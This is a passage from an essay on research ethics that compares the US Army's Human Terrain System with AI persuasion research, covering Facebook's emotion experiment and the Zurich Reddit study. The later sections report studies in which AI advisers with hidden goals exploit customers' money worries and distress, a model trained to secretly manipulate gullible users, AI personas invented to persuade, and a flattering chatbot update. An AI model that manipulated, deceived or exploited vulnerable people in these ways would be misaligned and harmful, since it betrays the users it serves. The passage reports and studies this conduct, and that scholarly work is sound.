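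A team was therefore exempt if it kept identifying details out of its notes, however sensitive its questions. If it recorded names, it was still exempt unless disclosure threatened one of the listed harms. The list omits physical danger, which is a greater concern in wartime interviews than in surveys of American taxpayers. An Iraqi who admitted to helping insurgents would have risked criminal liability, a listed harm, but a farmer whom insurgents might kill for talking had no clear protection. Exempt research is also free from the regulations' consent requirements.

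In 2007 the programme's managers asked Army lawyers at the Training and Doctrine Command for a letter confirming that HTS was exempt. They asked again every quarter for two years before they got it, and teams were in the field throughout. Jennifer Clark, by then deputy director of HTS's social science directorate, considered most of the teams' work not to be research under the ethical guidelines. She made an exception for the surveys that a higher-level unit carried out with local staff.

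Clark had a case, because the regulations define research as systematic investigation meant to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", and a report on one district for one commander arguably doesn't qualify. But HTS described its own mission as conducting "social science research" and used that description to attract scholars, so the programme benefited from having the same work treated as research in recruiting but not in ethics review.

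In 2009 five social scientists who had served on the teams wrote ethics guidelines, with help from colleagues still in Iraq and Afghanistan. The social scientists came from disciplines with different ethical traditions. One person familiar with the effort told Sims that trying to agree on common standards in such a group "of course, doesn't work".

The Army Human Research Protections Office, which oversees research on people, made a formal inquiry in 2010, when Congress was already scrutinising HTS. The office asked to meet the managers and see documents, and HTS called in social scientists from across the Defense Department. The office accepted that the programme was exempt, though its discussions with HTS were mainly about whether the teams did research, which fell under its rules, or intelligence, which did not. An anthropologist who knew the programme told Sims that there had been "a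 fair amount of shenanigans" to keep HTS away from review.

HTS nevertheless had to accept some form of review, because Congress had suspended its funding and its managers needed the money restored. By November 2013 it was participating fully in the Army office's process. A team wrote a research proposal and sent it to HTS's senior social scientist, who checked it and reported it to the office. A questionnaire established whether the work was exempt. Clark said the form took "two minutes to fill out", though a team had to complete it before submitting any proposal to its commanding officer. HTS had been calling itself an intelligence asset since 2011, which by the office's own distinction should have put it outside the process.

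A former member defended the earlier arrangement by comparing full review to making an anthropology student in an African village contact a committee before every interview. Commanders often wanted answers within days or even hours, so this is a fair objection to reviewing each interview, but a poor one to review in general. Students normally get one approval for a whole project before they leave, and HTS could have sought the same for a standard way of conducting interviews. The two-minute form shows that some check was possible during a war, but the office can't have learned much from such a short form about how soldiers would stand during an interview or where the notes would go.

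### Facebook's experiment on emotion

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered what 689,003 of its users saw in their News Feeds, the stream of friends' posts on the site's main page. The researchers wanted to know whether people catch emotions from what they read. A program classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word from a standard list. It then hid some of the positive posts from some users and some of the negative posts from others. Each targeted post had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of being hidden each time the user loaded the page. For comparison groups, the program hid a similar number of posts at random.

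Users who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. Adam Kramer of Facebook and Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock of Cornell University published these results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2014. They wrote that users had agreed to Facebook's data policy when they opened their accounts, "constituting informed consent for this research".

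The Facebook experiment did not meet the four elements of informed consent on any ordinary understanding of them. Users did not know the experiment existed, so they could not understand or refuse it, and the only way out was to stop using Facebook. It is also unclear whether Facebook's policy allowed the study. Social Science Space's *On the Ethics of Facebook and Drawing the Right Conclusions* (2014) raised doubts about whether the clauses on research were in force at the time, and Facebook did not add the word "research" to its policy until the May after the experiment.

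Critics of Facebook's experiment objected to the lack of real consent and meaningful outside review, according to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*. Cornell's review board had decided that the experiment did not fall under its programme because Facebook had conducted it for internal purposes, although both Cornell researchers had helped to design it. The journal requires authors to follow the Common Rule, but *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014) explained that the rule did not bind Facebook, as a private company, or stop the researchers from using its data. Inder Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, defended the decision to publish but was concerned that Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out.

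The reaction surprised the researchers, the journal and Facebook, judging by the apologies that followed (Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler, 2019, *Unexpected expectations*). *Research Ethical Norms, Guidance and the Internet* also cites defenders of the study, including the bioethicist Michelle Meyer, who found it morally acceptable and wanted more such research. One argument for the study is that Facebook's algorithm was already choosing which posts people saw, with unknown effects on their mood, and the experiment was a way to measure those effects. If companies face outrage only when they publish, they may keep experimenting and stop publishing.

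That is a good argument for running experiments and publishing the results, but not for running them without consent. In its 2020 election studies, Facebook asked users for explicit permission before changing their feeds. People who consent may differ from those who don't, which can make the results less representative of the whole population, but the studies were still possible.

Facebook set up an internal review panel for research in October 2014. Its members were the company's own researchers, engineers, lawyers and policy staff.

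### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

A university ethics committee did examine the best-known undisclosed experiment on AI persuasion. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. None of the people who read or answered the comments knew they were in a study.

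The AI sometimes invented a life story to suit the argument. Its accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A second AI model searched people's earlier posts for their age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics so that the replies could be tailored to them. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* printed the instructions for this model, in which the researchers falsely told it that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". The stated purpose was to stop the model from worrying about ethics or privacy, so the researchers evidently knew what consent would have required.

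The forum's moderators made the study public in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it. *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025) reports that the researchers defended the study by saying that people come to this forum for counterarguments, that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that they had checked every comment for harm. They admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-written comments but thought the subject was important enough to justify doing so. Their draft paper reported that the AI was three to six times as successful as humans at changing minds.

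The ethics committee had seen the plan in April 2024 as one of four proposed studies. It called this one "exceptionally challenging" and made three recommendations: justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and follow the platform's rules in full. The researchers did not inform participants beforehand and knowingly broke the rules. They could do so because the committee's assessments are not legally binding, according to the university.

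According to Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, the committee had approved arguments based on general values, but the researchers switched to replies tailored to personal details without seeking approval. This was a major change because they were now secretly profiling people as well as secretly persuading them.

The university's account of its responsibility is hard to follow. According to the moderators, it investigated their complaint, gave the principal investigator a formal warning, and declined to block publication, saying the insights were important and the risks minimal. It later said the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the study started, and that nobody from the university was working on the project when it took place (Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*). If so, a researcher obtained an opinion from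 one institution and used it after leaving. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo she did not know whether to investigate the university or individuals.

Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The researchers apologised and decided not to publish. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, they also permanently gave up using the data.

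Researchers may sometimes study people without first asking for their consent. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, described the usual conditions in a 2025 Horizons interview, *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*. The risk must be no greater than in daily life, there must be no other way to answer the question, and the knowledge gained must be valuable enough to justify the study. As soon as possible afterwards, the researchers must explain what they did and let people remove their data. To study people inside a community, they also need permission from whoever looks after it, as they would from a school before observing its pupils.

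Hurst would have required the moderators' permission, and thought the false trauma therapist probably meant the study was not low-risk. She admitted she might not have foreseen this persona had she been on the committee. It is debatable whether another method would have worked. Paid volunteers can agree to a debate without knowing whether their opponent is a person or a machine, as they did in the 2026 experiments comparing AI with expert debaters. But these volunteers know they are in a study, and the Zurich team wanted to see what happens when people don't know.

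OpenAI tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of discussions from the same forum, without deceiving anyone there. The moderators compared this favourably with the Zurich study and told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who asked first.

After the scandal, the committee promised stricter review and coordination with online communities before experiments. The University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), its September guide for applicants, sets strict general rules. Participants must agree before a study begins, and in an online study they must click on a statement of consent rather than simply carry on. Researchers who collect data covertly must explain this immediately afterwards and get written permission to use the data. However, the guide has no rule on online communities. For projects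 that cover several studies, it also leaves researchers to judge whether a change of plan needs a new application.

### Google DeepMind's committee and paid volunteers

Google DeepMind's own review board, the Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee, supervised its nine studies of manipulation. Independent academics chair the committee. This is a clear improvement on Facebook's panel of employees, because a professor with a post elsewhere can refuse a study without risking a career. But the company created the committee and could presumably dissolve it, and outsiders cannot see which studies it has rejected or changed. HTS's managers, by contrast, had to answer to an office they did not control, although it required little of them.

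Akbulut and colleagues recruited participants through crowd-working platforms, websites where people do small online tasks for pay. When they consented, participants knew they were joining a study but not that the chatbot had a hidden goal. Afterwards, the researchers showed them a video and a written explanation and made them pass a comprehension quiz. Few studies test understanding so directly, though participants took this quiz only after the persuasion.

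The comparison with HTS fails on voluntariness. A person at home can ignore an advertised study or close the browser halfway through and lose only a small payment. Some crowd workers feel some pressure to finish because they depend on this income and worry about their ratings, but a villager facing a foreign army is under far more pressure. If consent were the only ethical problem with HTS, an AI developer could solve most of it by experimenting only on paid volunteers and explaining the study to them afterwards.

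Developers also experiment on their users, not only on paid volunteers. When a company gives half its users a new version of a chatbot and measures which half comes back more often, it is running an experiment much like Facebook's. Its staff would call this product testing, and most of these tests are harmless, such as moving a button. A test of whether a warmer tone makes lonely users talk for longer would be riskier, but the users would have agreed only to the same terms of service.

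### Research on users' conversations

Some research changes nothing for the user. For example, developers can look for signs of influence in their large stores of past conversations, as Anthropic did in its study of people who let Claude make personal decisions for them.

The r/changemyview moderators distinguished observing people from manipulating them, as many ethicists would. Using a program to count how often users ask for medical advice does not change the advice. If the program removes names and no person reads the text, the risk to each user is small, and the benefit to others may be large. Asking permission for every count would be impractical and would exclude people who ignore the requests.

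Still, terms of service inform chatbot users no better than they informed Facebook's users. People tell chatbots about illnesses and failing marriages because they want help, and many would be surprised that a researcher might study what they wrote. People who post publicly at least know that strangers can read their posts, but even then researchers often don't ask for consent. According to Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?*, a 2021 review found that only 13.9 per cent of studies using Reddit data mentioned ethics review. Minna Lyons of Liverpool John Moores University and her colleagues had ethical approval for their study of one Reddit community, but they retracted it after members complained that it had distressed them.

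A developer could improve consent without asking users about each study. It could tell them in one plain sentence that researchers analyse conversations to learn how the chatbot influences people, and offer a switch to turn this off. Users could then keep their worst moments out of the research.

### Which rules bind a company

Most of the legal duties in this area depend on who pays for the research, where it takes place or what data it uses.

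| Rules | When they cover a company's research | What they require |
|---|---|---|
| US Common Rule | A federal agency funds or specifically regulates it | Review and consent, unless an exemption applies |
| Maryland law | It takes place in Maryland | The same, with the same exemptions |
| EU data protection law | It uses personal data of people in the EU | A legal ground for using the data, which need not be consent |
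| EU AI Act | It tests a high-risk AI system on people in real conditions | Informed consent, with narrow exceptions |
| Swiss Human Research Act | It concerns disease or the human body | Approval by a cantonal ethics committee |

In most of the United States, a developer that pays for its own persuasion research can conduct it without a review board. Regulators can act if the developer deceives consumers, for instance by breaking its own privacy policy, but that is weaker protection than a review of the plan beforehand. If the Defense Department paid for the research under one of its contracts with AI companies, the developer would come under the same regulations as HTS, with the same exemptions.

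An exemption for interviews would not obviously cover a persuasion experiment. Fresno State's *Federal Regulations & Policy for Research Subjects* reproduces the revised wording that civilian agencies use, under which exempt research may include *only* interactions such as surveys and interviews. A chatbot that tries to change someone's mind does more than interview them. A newer exemption covers brief, harmless experiments on adults who agree in advance. If researchers intend to deceive participants, they must first tell them that they will be misled or left unaware of the study's purpose. Researchers could easily add such a sentence to a persuasion study, but the Zurich team could not have used this exemption.

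Maryland is an exception. Since October 2002, its law has applied the federal standards to all research on people in the state, whoever pays for it, and has required review boards to show their minutes to anyone who asks, after removing confidential material (Maryland Attorney General). James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, two law professors in Maryland, argued in 2014 that Facebook's experiment had broken this law. If every state had a similar law, outsiders could find out what a developer's ethics committee had discussed.

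European data protection law reaches further because it applies to the use of personal data. It does not cover truly anonymous data, but a company that studies identifiable conversations needs a legal ground. If the company relies on consent, that consent must be specific, informed and as easy to withdraw as to give, so a clause deep in the terms of service is not enough. The company can often rely on its "legitimate interests" instead, and then it must tell users and let them object but need not ask them first. The law is stricter about data on health, religion and political opinions, all of which come up in conversations with chatbots.

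The AI Act's consent rule comes closest to covering persuasion research, since the Act's high-risk category includes systems intended to influence how people vote. A company that tested such a system on real voters would need their informed consent. A general-purpose chatbot isn't intended to influence votes, even if it can, so the rule would seldom apply to the companies that measure persuasion.

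Swiss law would have done little to stop the Reddit experiment even if everyone involved had stayed at the university. The University of Zurich tells applicants that research collecting only behavioural data usually falls outside the Human Research Act. That leaves review to the faculty committee, whose advice the researchers could ignore.

### Consent on behalf of other people

Agreeing to be studied is different from agreeing to what someone later does with the findings. Suppose thirty men in an Afghan valley of three thousand people freely agree to be interviewed by an HTS researcher. They say that young men join the insurgents mainly to pay for weddings. The brigade can then offer loans or watch anyone who is about to marry. Either policy affects the whole valley, and the thirty men had no authority to accept it for the others.

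The **studied population** is the whole group that findings describe, most of whom never took part in the research. In the valley, it is a hundred times larger than the group of men interviewed. The ten thousand people in Google DeepMind's studies represent hundreds of millions who use chatbots. A participant who learns afterwards that the chatbot was trying to manipulate people can ask the researchers to delete the conversation. Deleting one of thousands will hardly change the average, and the company can still use that average to make its next model safer or more persuasive.

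Researchers could give participants more say over their transcripts than they usually get. The University of Zurich recommends offering separate choices for video and sound recordings, so that someone can allow their use in research but refuse their use in teaching. Persuasion researchers could likewise ask participants whether their transcripts may be used to train another model. This would have mattered in the 2025 persuasion study, for which the researchers trained their reward model on participants' conversations. But a participant who refused still could not stop researchers from learning which arguments work.

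Consulting a community's representatives can fill part of the gap. Moderators can speak for a forum, and elders can speak for a village, though less reliably. *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media* argues for involving the people affected in decisions about experiments on social media. A developer could consult panels of users, including some who are lonely or very young, before it studies who is easiest to influence. The panels could object to a study or suggest safeguards, but they would be unelected and could not consent for everyone who will use the product.

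Review boards are not meant to fill the gap either. Under the Common Rule, they should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy, among a study's risks. This is sensible because a committee that had to predict every use of a finding might never approve anything. But if the volunteers were safe and well informed, a board could properly approve a study of which arguments work best on grieving people without considering how a company might use the findings on other grieving people.

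## Harm to the people studied

A review board that checks only whether volunteers are safe will miss most of the harm that HTS's critics feared. The critics worried about villagers who answered a team's questions, but also about neighbours who had never met a social scientist and might die because of what the team wrote.

### Three kinds of harm

Suppose a researcher spends a month asking traders in a market town how they pay bribes. An official sees one trader talking to the researcher and closes the trader's stall, which is harm to a participant. The police then read the researcher's report, learn that the money passes through tea sellers, and arrest every tea seller in town. This is harm through **downstream use**, meaning what other people do with data or findings after the researcher hands them over, and it falls on the whole studied population. The following year, nobody will open the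 door to a nurse with a questionnaire about child health, because the first researcher has damaged public trust and made other people's research harder.

Anyone in the market can connect the closed stall with the interview. But an investigator could not explain the arrests without knowing what the police had read, or the closed doors without knowing how the town would otherwise have treated the nurse. The evidence about HTS and AI is uneven because some harms are easier to trace to their causes than others.

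### Deaths in the field

Three HTS researchers died after attacks. Michael Bhatia, 31, was writing a doctorate at Oxford on why Afghan fighters fought. On 7 May 2008, a roadside bomb killed him and two soldiers as he travelled to a remote part of Khost to start negotiations between tribes. On 24 June 2008, a bomb in a district council building in Sadr City, Baghdad, killed Nicole Suveges along with American soldiers, embassy staff and Iraqi officials.

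On 4 November 2008 Paula Loyd was surveying the Afghan village of Chehel Gazi with an Army platoon. She had been talking to a man named Abdul Salam when he threw petrol over her and set her on fire. Her teammate Don Ayala helped soldiers catch him as he ran. About ten minutes later, after hearing how badly Loyd was hurt, Ayala shot the captured man in the head. Loyd died of her burns on 7 January 2009, aged 36.

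Prosecutors charged Ayala with second-degree murder, under a law that lets American courts try contractors for crimes abroad. He pleaded guilty to voluntary manslaughter and received five years' probation and a $12,500 fine, according to JURIST's *US military contractor gets probation after pleading guilty to shooting Afghan detainee* (2009). The maximum sentence was eight years in prison. Explaining his decision, Judge Claude Hilton said that the attack on Loyd would have provoked anyone who saw it, and that it happened "certainly in the middle of a war", according to Fox News' *Ex military contractor given probation not jail in slaying of Afghan man*.

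Salam's death is the clearest documented case of an HTS team member killing someone the team had just interviewed. It shows how much power a team had over the people it met, since Salam was a prisoner and the team member standing over him was armed. It is not evidence that research findings were dangerous, because nothing he told Loyd led to his death.

Much less is known about the people who answered questions and went home. Insurgents in both countries killed civilians for cooperating with foreign troops, so being seen with a patrol was a risk. No public record shows whether any interviewee was killed for talking to a team. Montgomery McFate advised leaving names out of reports, which kept interviewees from being identified in the brigade's files but also made it much harder for anyone to check on them later. Zenia Helbig, who trained with HTS in 2007, said that four months of classes included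 no discussion of the harm that might come to Iraqis or Afghans. Other recruits remembered a heated debate about protecting a source, so the training may have varied between classes.

### Did team data help the Army choose whom to attack?

The gravest charge against HTS was that the Army used its findings to decide whom to kill or capture. In October 2007, McFate told a radio interviewer that the programme did not exist to identify "the bad actors", because the military already had an intelligence apparatus for that. *Mapping Afghanistan's Human Terrain*, an article from the US military's news service, DVIDS, says that analysts' work "is not used for targeting", but also that the information went to a research centre at Fort Leavenworth, where other government agencies could obtain it. HTS's managers could say what their own teams intended, but they could hardly vouch for how everyone in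 those agencies would use the findings.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "targeting". The Army uses it to mean choosing people or places and deciding what to do about them, which might be a raid, a radio broadcast or a new well. The charge against HTS concerns lethal targeting, but an officer who says that a team's report informed targeting may mean that it helped a village get a clinic.

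Audrey Roberts, an HTS social scientist in Khost, accepted in a 2009 newspaper interview that her work might inform targeting of either kind. She wanted as many soldiers as possible to have it, because "there are people out there who are looking for bad guys to kill" and she did not want them to act without it. This is a serious defence, since a soldier who understands a village may be less likely to kill the wrong person, but in making it she also conceded that she did not control how her work was used.

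Gian Gentile, an Army officer who had commanded a squadron in Baghdad, made a similar point as a criticism. Without citing a particular attack, he argued that the teams added, in a general and subtle way, to the knowledge commanders use to find and kill the enemy.

Davies defends the programme in *The Truth About Human Terrain Teams*, but mentions commanders who demanded that their team help with "kinetic targeting", the military term for targeting with force. To their credit, the teams refused. But the demands show that some officers thought the teams' knowledge would be useful for targeting, and the teams could not take back the reports they had already filed.

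Teams sometimes took an interest in targeting information without a commander suggesting it. In the Missouri training exercise, Jennifer Clark was the only member of her team who objected to this interest, though the same people may have behaved differently in Iraq.

#### Maps, charts and shared files

The teams' software could serve either purpose. Mapping the Human Terrain, or MAP-HT, combined digital maps with programs for drawing link charts, which show each person as a dot and each relationship as a line. One of these programs, Analyst's Notebook, is popular with police and intelligence analysts. Suppose two feuding families speak only through one uncle. Every path between the families on the chart runs through him, so a mediator would want to visit him first. A planner who believes the families are making bombs together could use the same chart to decide to arrest him.

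Pentagon officials had both uses in mind. A budget document described the software as a way to win over the population, but also to expose bomb-making networks and use the information as "an element of combat power". In February 2007, when the first team reached Khost, a senior official's slides on precision weapons stated that mapping the human terrain "enables the entire kill chain", the series of steps from finding an enemy to attacking. These documents show officials' hopes but don't record what any team did.

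Social scientists may have used the MAP-HT software very little. The 2008 training schedule set aside three weeks for tools, but according to Sims, the course that began in August 2011 gave social scientists only one hour with it. Ordinary military checklists probably shaped their reports more than the software did. Teams often had to sort their findings under headings such as political, economic and social. Sims traces this scheme to a war game in 2000, where it was meant to help planners strike points in a network. Arranging a report on irrigation under these headings makes it easier for a planner looking for targets to use.

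Teams lost control of their reports once these reached the military's secret network. They also received information from the military. A May 2007 briefing on the programme listed patrol debriefings and special operations forces among the teams' planned sources.

Roberto González and David Price, two of HTS's leading critics, claim in CounterPunch's *Remaking the Human Terrain* (2015) that leaked information demonstrated that HTS data was used in targeting, but they do not describe a resulting attack. Their more concrete evidence is a set of 2015 job advertisements from contractors for US Special Operations Command, who were seeking "human terrain analysts", a job title HTS had also used. Several asked for "advanced targeting skills", and two wanted experience of "identifying vulnerabilities for exploitation". HTS had closed by then, and this was a different command. The advertisements make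 it more believable that the Army found such knowledge useful for lethal targeting, but they can't show what a team in Khost or Baghdad did in 2008.

#### Why nobody can settle it

To prove the charge, an investigator would have to show that a team's report mentioned a person or a house, that a planner read and relied on it, and that soldiers then attacked. Planners combine many sources, including phone intercepts, informants' tips and patrol reports. No public record links an attack to the team reports that planners had read, and HTS is not known to have kept track of who used its work. The assessors whom Congress sent in 2010 interviewed 19 of the 71 commanders the teams had supported. Even a candid commander would struggle to remember, a year or two later, whether a paragraph about a family's relatives had influenced a decision to raid its house.

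The missing records are just as much a problem for HTS's defenders. Even if most team reports were useless for finding insurgents, a single useful one could have led to deaths. Defenders also can't show how often a team's knowledge of a feud prevented a raid based on a rival's false tip. The best remaining test would be to search a sample of brigades' targeting files for HTS material, but such files are normally secret, if they still exist.

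### AI advisers with hidden aims

Researchers can test directly whether an AI system will exploit a person's weakness. In a randomised trial by Sahand Sabour and colleagues, 233 people discussed financial and emotional decisions, such as which product to buy or how to handle a conflict, with an AI adviser. One group's adviser tried to help. The second group's adviser had the hidden aim of steering the person towards a worse option, and the third group's had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics.

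In the results the team released in 2025, 62 per cent of people whose adviser had a hidden aim moved towards the harmful option in financial decisions, compared with 36 per cent of those with the honest adviser. In emotional decisions the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. The list of tactics made almost no difference, so the hidden aim alone was enough to produce the effect. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises a later version of the study, in which the odds of choosing the inferior option rose five- to eightfold. A fivefold rise in odds would raise a 20 per cent chance of choosing it to about 56 per cent. Participants still rated the manipulative advisers as helpful. However, the choices were hypothetical, and people may be more careful with their own money.

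Jiang and colleagues tested whether ordinary customer service assistants would exploit a weakness that the customer had mentioned. They wrote 540 everyday decisions with two options each, such as whether to take an airline's $150 voucher or a $420 refund. For each decision, they asked each of 15 models 20 times which option it recommended, and kept only the decisions on which that model was consistent. Then they secretly told the model to sell the customer the other option. Any increase in recommendations for that option therefore came from the sales goal.

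The customer's message also contained a personal detail, such as that money was extremely tight, or its opposite, that money was not an issue. The researchers counted how often the assistant used this detail as a reason to buy. To isolate the effect of vulnerability, they compared how much the sales goal increased such replies for each detail and its opposite. Suppose the goal raises them from 2 to 20 per cent among anxious customers and from 1 to 12 per cent among calm ones. The increases are 18 and 11 points, so the additional exploitation of anxiety is 7 points.

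Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the sales goal, and 12 exploited distress or money worries. One assistant had always recommended the refund when it had no sales goal. When it was given one and the customer was short of money, it told the customer to take the voucher "considering how tight things are right now".

| Models | Extra exploitation of distress, in points | Extra exploitation of money worries, in points |
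|---|---|---|
| Nine open models, told the goal | 6.7 | 10.4 |
| The same models, promised points for success | 11.6 | 15.8 |
| Google's newest model in the test, told the goal | 19.4 | 21.6 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, told the goal | no significant rise | −6.7 |

The assistants did not exploit every weakness. Customers who admitted to knowing little about the subject faced slightly less pressure of this kind than those who said they understood it, and having nobody to talk to made no difference. They also used different tactics for different weaknesses, offering anxious customers relief and telling customers who were short of money that the purchase was really a saving.

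OpenAI's models changed a great deal between generations. GPT-4.1-mini behaved like the open models, but GPT-5.4-mini advised a customer who was short of money not to buy the seat selection it was told to sell. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the sales goal in at most about 2 per cent of replies. A developer can therefore build a model that resists such instructions.

The customers and companies were imaginary, each exchange was one message and one reply, and the team measured what the assistant wrote, not what a customer would have done. Even so, the result weakens one comparison with HTS. The brigade in Paktia needed an anthropologist to notice the widows' poverty, while these assistants needed only a customer who mentioned being poor. They did not need a researcher's study of how to exploit that poverty, so keeping research on vulnerability secret would not have stopped them.

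The study also produced a possible defence. Jiang and colleagues used the replies to train programs to distinguish exploitative sales talk from other sales talk. The programs were 79 per cent accurate, or 83 per cent when they also saw the customer's message. But when the company had told the assistant to hide its goal, programs trained only on open sales talk were little better than chance at identifying whether the company or the model itself had caused the pressure. A regulator could therefore find the exploitation and still struggle to hold the company responsible.

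Training can create the same behaviour without a sales goal. Marcus Williams and colleagues trained models to win approval from simulated users, and found that a model could learn to identify the most gullible users and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly, even when only 2 per cent of users were gullible. A safety test that measured only average behaviour across users would probably miss this.

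### Distress and emotional reliance

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied longer-term chatbot use in a trial published in March 2025. For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or free conversation. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and signs of problematic use.

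People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with others. But the researchers set only a minimum amount of use, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The effects of the random assignments were smaller and mixed. Talking about personal matters, for example, slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce dependence. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier overall.

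In October 2025 OpenAI had 800 million weekly users. It estimated that, in a given week, 0.07 per cent of them (about 560,000 people) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent (about 1.2 million) had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 per cent (also about 1.2 million) showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT has made worse. OpenAI also said that its latest model answered acceptably in 91 per cent of a set of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 per cent for the previous version.

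In January 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. It found that some people regretted decisions they had let the model make, and that about one conversation in 1,300 carried a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality. Users showed signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300, and such problems were more likely in those conversations. Users tended to rate the risky conversations more highly than others, so a company that trains a model on users' ratings may reward the behaviour it should prevent.

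OpenAI had already made a mistake of this kind in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. It withdrew the update within days and explained that it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the ratings and small-scale trials looked good, and OpenAI released the update anyway.

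The best evidence of exploitation in products that people use comes from companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School studied 1,200 farewells on six popular apps in 2025. In more than a third, the chatbot appealed to the user's guilt, acted needy or hinted that the user would miss something. In experiments, these replies made people send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. Many of these people were angry or curious rather than happy to stay.

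In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility and says the chatbot urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides can argue over what ChatGPT wrote because the conversations exist in writing, unlike the Human Terrain System's interviews in Afghan villages. ChatGPT's part in his death is still hard to establish.

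Nobody outside the companies can check whether a developer has ever used a finding about vulnerable users to keep them talking or sell them something. A similar dispute arose in 2017, when *The Australian* obtained a document in which Facebook told an advertiser that the company could detect when teenagers felt "insecure" or "worthless". Facebook said that it had never let advertisers target people by their emotional state. The document proved that Facebook had studied this vulnerability, but, as with HTS, outsiders had no record of how anyone had used the knowledge.

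### A small harm to many, or a severe harm to a few

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users and slightly favours products whose makers pay its developer. Each user asks it one shopping question a year, and the favoured product costs $10 more than an equally good alternative. If this bias changes what 2% of users buy, 20 million people lose $10 each, almost all without noticing, for a total of $200 million a year.

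Suppose the same bias also leads one user in a million, somebody already in debt, to take out a bad loan and lose $50,000. Then 1,000 people lose a total of $50 million. The small harm is four times as large in money, but losing $10 changes nothing in most people's lives, while someone who loses $50,000 may lose their home. The severe harm is worse overall if ruining one person is more than 20,000 times as bad as taking $10 from another, and many people would accept that it is.

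An experiment would be much more likely to detect the small harm than the ruinous one. If 10,000 people took part and half of them used the biased chatbot, researchers would have roughly an even chance of detecting a two-percentage-point change in what people chose. But there would be only about a 1 in 200 chance that the bias ruined even one of the 5,000 people exposed to it. To find people who were ruined, a developer would have to search its conversation records and complaints, or study people in debt separately.

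Human sales staff can also be biased, but their biases differ and partly cancel out across an economy. A single model can push all its customers in the same direction. Critics of HTS feared a more concentrated harm, since one mistaken raid could destroy a household while changing little for the rest of the valley.

### A war zone and a consumer product

The most important difference between military research and research at an AI company is that an army may lawfully try to kill some of the people it studies. If a team's report had led soldiers to an insurgent commander, many officers would have called the report a success. A company has no legitimate reason to harm any of its users, so its staff can object to an exploitative use of their findings without opposing the company's stated purpose.

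Users can also leave, complain to a regulator or sue, none of which a villager facing a brigade could do. These options offer the least protection to the people described in research on vulnerability. Someone who has come to depend on a chatbot may not want to leave it, and a teenager may not know that anything is wrong.

A military report could also lead soldiers to a particular house, while a persuasion experiment yields an average over thousands of people. This difference is less reassuring when a chatbot remembers what each user has told it, because an approach that worked on anxious people in the experiment can then be used on the particular users whose chats show they are anxious.

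### Trust in other researchers

The damage that one project does to others is the hardest to measure, but economists have measured it in one case. In 2011 the CIA organised a fake hepatitis vaccination drive in Abbottabad, Pakistan, hoping to obtain DNA from Osama bin Laden's family. When the story came out, the Taliban used it to argue that vaccination was a Western plot. Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann later found that child vaccination rates fell by 23 to 39 per cent in the districts with the most support for Islamist parties, relative to those with the least.

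Nobody has made a similar calculation for HTS. Anthropologists feared that people in other countries would take them for spies, because HTS had sent civilian scholars, some of them armed, into villages with soldiers. This effect is hard to measure because families that refuse interviews seldom explain why, and suspicion of foreign researchers is much older than the programme.

Research on AI persuasion has already upset one community, the Reddit forum in the Zurich experiment. No one seems to have measured how many members stopped posting or became less willing to help other researchers. A loss of trust in chatbots could also harm users, because people who suspect that a company studies their loneliness may stop mentioning it to the company's chatbot, which then can't suggest where to find help.

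## Condemnation by professional associations

Many anthropologists who feared that HTS would damage trust in their own research wanted their professional body to disown it. The American Anthropological Association (AAA) had no authority over the Army and could not stop anyone from taking a job, but on 31 October 2007 it told its members, and the people they studied, that it thought HTS was wrong.

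### Condemnations, bans and sanctions

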